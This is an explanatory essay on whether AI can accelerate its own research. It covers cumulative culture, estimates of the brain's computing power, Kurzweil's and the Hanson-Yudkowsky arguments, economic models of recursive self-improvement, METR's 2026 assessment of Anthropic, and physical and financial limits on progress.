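Humans adapt quickly because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. *The cultural evolution of technology*, by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, gives the example of the Central Inuit of the Canadian Arctic, who depended on caribou-skin clothing, snow houses, seal-fat lamps and multi-part harpoons. In 1846 a British expedition under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice near King William Island, where Inuit had lived for at least 700 years. His men had two winters to learn how to live there, but all of them died.

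Genes change only as some individuals leave more descendants than others, which takes many generations. People can copy a better tool from a neighbour and improve it within one lifetime. Charles Perreault compared 573 changes in the size of pots, projectile points and houses with changes in the size of fossil jaws, teeth and thigh bones. The artefacts changed about 50 times as fast per generation as the fossils, after allowing for the time each change took.

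The gene that lets northern European adults digest milk took about 5,000 years, or 200 generations of 25 years, to become common. At 50 times that rate, a similar cultural change would take four generations, or a century. North American blacksmiths took about that long to develop an axe with a heavier, flat-backed head. The match is only rough because Perreault measured changes in size, not usefulness.

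Computing has improved much faster than axes did, but people with ordinary brains did nearly all the work. The fact that engineering outpaces genetic evolution therefore doesn't show that it can outpace human thought.

### Counting the brain's operations

People often compare AI with a single human mind by estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain.

In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with about a billion operations a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at 10^14 operations a second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods in a report for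 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, but considered a much wider range plausible.

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts. The brain uses about 20 watts.

| Estimate | Operations per second | B200 chips needed | Power |
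|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 0.04 | 44 watts |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 0.44 | 440 watts |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 8.9 | 8,900 watts |

By Carlsmith's estimate, one chip already has more than twice the brain's raw computing power, though it uses about 22 times as much energy per operation. The real energy gap is larger, because programs rarely run a chip at full speed and data centres also need power for cooling.

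Two systems that perform the same number of operations can differ in ability, because ability depends on what the operations do. A chip that sorts numbers at 10^15 operations a second learns nothing. The number of operations used in training doesn't determine ability either. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 9.5 × 10^23 in 30 years. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 70 times that many to train GPT-5, and Moonshot used about six times as many to train Kimi K2.5, yet neither model surpasses every 30-year-old at everything.

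AI models' abilities are uneven. Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than human experts on TasteVal, while Fable 5 failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. People also learn from far less text. Someone might hear or read a few hundred million words by adulthood, whereas developers train large models on more than ten trillion tokens.

A company can copy a trained AI model onto as many chips as it can afford, an advantage over a single mind that these calculations leave out. A person needs decades to become an expert and cannot pass that expertise on directly.

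### One machine against a whole culture

Someone who outperforms every individual scientist may still know much less than all of them together. *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) argues against the singularity, the idea that machines will design ever better machines until they leave humans far behind. It attributes human success more to cumulative culture than to raw intelligence, and concludes that a machine with greater intelligence alone would probably not outcompete humanity.

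One of Levy's examples comes from an 1861 expedition across Australia. The explorers saw Aboriginal people grind nardoo seeds into powder for cakes and did the same, but they missed an earlier step, roasting the seed cases. The food they made deprived them of vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths. Levy also cites an experiment in which an adult used a rake inefficiently to reach sweets. Chimpanzees turned the rake over so that it worked better, while children tended to copy the adult. He concludes that copying local methods often serves people better than reasoning from scratch.

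Language models are first trained on a large part of humanity's written culture, and agents can read the latest public code, so they are not the isolated machines that Levy had most reason to doubt. Levy allows that an AI with access to culture could exceed human intellectual powers. His argument is therefore more useful for explaining what AI needs than for setting a limit on what it can do.

The agent experiments fit that account. GPT-5.5 saved six times as many training steps when it could read other people's speedrun entries, though the two tests differed in other ways. Written culture is also incomplete, and ByteDance's trouble with DeepSeek's paper resembles the explorers' trouble with the nardoo recipe.

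Levy expects AI systems to value human survival because groups reason better when their members think differently. If three people judge a question independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A thousand copies of a model with the same accuracy would still be right only 80% of the time if they all made the same mistakes. But this is a weak guarantee for humans, because companies could get variety by training different models, and people would have to judge well enough to improve the group's answers.

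### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil argued that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. When one approach nears its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another takes over. In a simple version of his model, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

Knowledge then grows exponentially. If spending on research also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

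Kurzweil thought the rate of progress was doubling every decade. Measured at the rate in 2000, the first decade of the century would bring 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240. The total for the ten decades is 20,460, hence his claim that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress.

Kurzweil also forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by about 2023. A leading gaming card of that time cost about $1,600 and performed about 1.7 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations a second. Computing had become much cheaper since 2001, but his forecast was about 200 times too high.

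The model's weak point is its assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. In the ideas production function, this means setting λ to 1 and φ to 0 and assuming that computers do all the research, which makes r exactly 1. Until recently, people did most of the research, and Moore's law continued only because companies hired many more researchers. Donoho rejects the singularity story for AI and attributes the field's progress to frictionless reproducibility instead.

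### Hanson and Yudkowsky on shared improvements

If AI begins to improve itself, the gains might spread to everyone or stay with one project. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that builds tools for improving its own tools and keeps them secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to improve tools in this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically more productive.

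Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that keep the winner of a technological race from getting far ahead. Rivals copy more when information leaks, and shared standards help them use what they learn. Firms that buy from one another also share in one another's gains. He therefore expected AI projects that traded improvements to advance together.

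Yudkowsky put more weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Engelbart's mouse did not improve its inventors' brains, but an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer, and it might do so faster than it could exchange improvements with others. Its improvements might also work only with its own design.

Hanson's mechanism works well when improvements spread faster than they compound, and Yudkowsky's scenario requires the opposite. If rivals copy every advance after four months, a leader whose efficiency doubles every eight months is always about 1.4 times as efficient as they are. If its efficiency doubles every month, it is 16 times as efficient, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times.

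Progress since 2008 has mostly matched Hanson's picture. A large industry produced today's AI, which needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky had expected. Methods such as GRPO spread between laboratories within months, and many companies used the same software. Since GPT-4, no model has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months.

Hanson's account of the technology fared worse. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he thought AI would begin with uploaded copies of human brains, but machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. He also looked favourably on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, but one general design, the Transformer, turned out to matter more than a large library of specialised parts. Companies exchange methods but can rarely combine the trained weights of different models, so Yudkowsky was partly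 right that AI systems would have trouble trading what they had learned.

None of this settles the main dispute, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once AI could do AI research, and until recently people did nearly all of it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has since replaced Hanson as the leading advocate of gradual change.

### When AI does the research

The ideas production function shows what changes if AI takes over research. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of compute and uses it to run AI researchers. If a model becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many, so research effort R grows in proportion to efficiency A. Replacing R with A in the production function gives

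dA/dt = δ A^(λ+φ)

and the percentage growth rate is δ A^(λ+φ−1). Growth speeds up if λ + φ is more than 1. For φ below 1, this is the same as saying that r = λ/(1−φ) is more than 1.

The table assumes that λ is 0.7 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months.

| φ | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 23% slower | 20 years |
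| 0.3 | 1 | Same speed | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 13% faster | 3.9 years |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only about five years, however many doublings there are. The equation then predicts infinite efficiency at a fixed date. Since that is impossible, something must eventually reduce r, but the equation does not show how far progress would get first.

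### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, the point at which progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or hardware. Full automation would not guarantee this, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

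Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

- **Returns to research (r).** They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** When efficiency rises 2.7-fold, a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one extra index point raises research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for it.

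With the first two values, the product exceeds 1 if each index point raises research effort by about 15%. To see whether AI was near that level, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

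The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a lower figure would put AI further below the threshold. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. For example, if productivity went from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, each of those points added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

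The estimate of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year when post-training is included. If research inputs are still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so AI would already have crossed it. But research inputs have probably grown faster too, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. We can't tell with confidence from these figures whether AI has crossed the threshold.

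Feedback can also speed up progress without becoming self-sustaining. If the product is 0.5, each 1% gain in efficiency from people and hardware leads to another 0.5% from better AI researchers, then 0.25%, and so on. The total approaches 2%, so progress is twice as fast but does not keep accelerating.

### When computing power runs short

Better algorithms may not help without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements worked mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model, in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

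C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company then doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 400, because it can now use more of the better algorithm. If capability worked this way, an AI that improved algorithms on fixed hardware would soon stop making progress.

Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work at small scale, as many university groups already do. No one knows how many such methods are left to find.

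Progress can also stall if AI helps with only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one of two equally long stages of training can at most double the overall speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think one is likely, because AI can more easily improve things it can test with few resources, such as the speed of a program, than choose a new architecture.

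### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine unusually closely whether this feedback had begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026, studied internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment. One of them had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

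Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there had been one large jump and no lasting change in speed.

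METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but said other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Such causes can have large effects, like the earlier acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

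The 80% figure is open to dispute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also use compute to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

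Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI raises effective labour 1.9-fold and Anthropic increases its experimental compute by the same factor, progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have made it 1.42 times as fast, a gain 47% as large. Whether the rest of the gain should be attributed to AI depends on whether Anthropic would have bought the extra compute anyway.

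If the pace of progress doubles once, the next three years bring six years of progress at the old rate, compared with 14 if the pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A feedback loop with about half the strength needed to sustain itself would also produce a single doubling, so METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has passed the threshold.

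Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thought the company had already reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the dramatic-acceleration threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

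### A closed loop

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research therefore comes from a company that keeps its best methods and models secret. This suggests that engineering can also compound in private. A company with enough researchers, chips and money can use each model to help build the next without publishing anything.

It does not show that secrecy is faster, because Anthropic also builds on public work such as the Transformer, and no one can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without that work.

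Part of the acceleration seems specific to Anthropic, since METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If secret methods explain the difference, they have not yet spread widely. But METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies' models might be better tuned to benchmarks. Either would distort the comparison.

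When private progress speeds up, the same delay in sharing leaves competitors further behind. Epoch AI measured gains of 14 points a year for the best models, and at that rate a competitor four months behind trails by about 5 points. At twice that rate, it would trail by about 9. If AI then does more of the research, the company with the better model will also be better at research, which is the advantage Yudkowsky had in mind.

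Companies spread some of the benefit by selling access to their models. For example, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun could use Claude to improve public code without knowing how Anthropic trained the model, though they had no access to models Anthropic had not yet released.

Anthropic's redactions also make METR's conclusions hard for outside researchers to check, including the one that matters most for forecasting. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

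### Experiments, data and physical limits

Faster thinking does not make experiments run faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 60 of which researchers spend waiting for results. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would finish in 60 days, making the project only 1.7 times as fast. But a better researcher might also need fewer experiments. If the AI used experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, the wait would fall to 26 days and the project would be 3.8 times as fast. Further gains would require more compute or better judgment.

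The objection is stronger outside computing. A clinical trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, whether a person or an AI designed it. AI can still help by choosing better candidates. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials, finding a new drug takes ten trials on average, and raising the success rate to one in five cuts that to five. Companies can also run several trials at once if they have the money and the patients.

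Data may limit AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Developers can probably gain from filtering web text only once, but they may be able to keep producing new exercises for reinforcement learning, perhaps with AI's help. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. An AI could therefore improve very quickly at such tasks and much more slowly at those that depend on experience of the world. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

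Physics also limits energy efficiency, but chips are still far from that limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A B200 chip uses about 4.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation, which is about 150,000 times the minimum if each operation erases 1,000 bits. Engineers could then double the chip's efficiency 17 times before reaching the limit, which would take 34 years at one doubling every two years.

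Money and electricity are likely to run short much sooner. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it will exceed the world's annual output, roughly $110 trillion, in 11 years. Local opposition can slow construction before then. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Better AI could ease the shortage of money by raising companies' revenue and economic output, but new power stations and chip factories take years to build.

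Most of these limits apply to people as well as machines. A human scientist also has to wait for a trial to finish and pay for electricity. The limits could keep science from advancing as fast as Kurzweil imagined without preventing AI from doing most of the thinking, because AI only has to outpace people who face the same delays.
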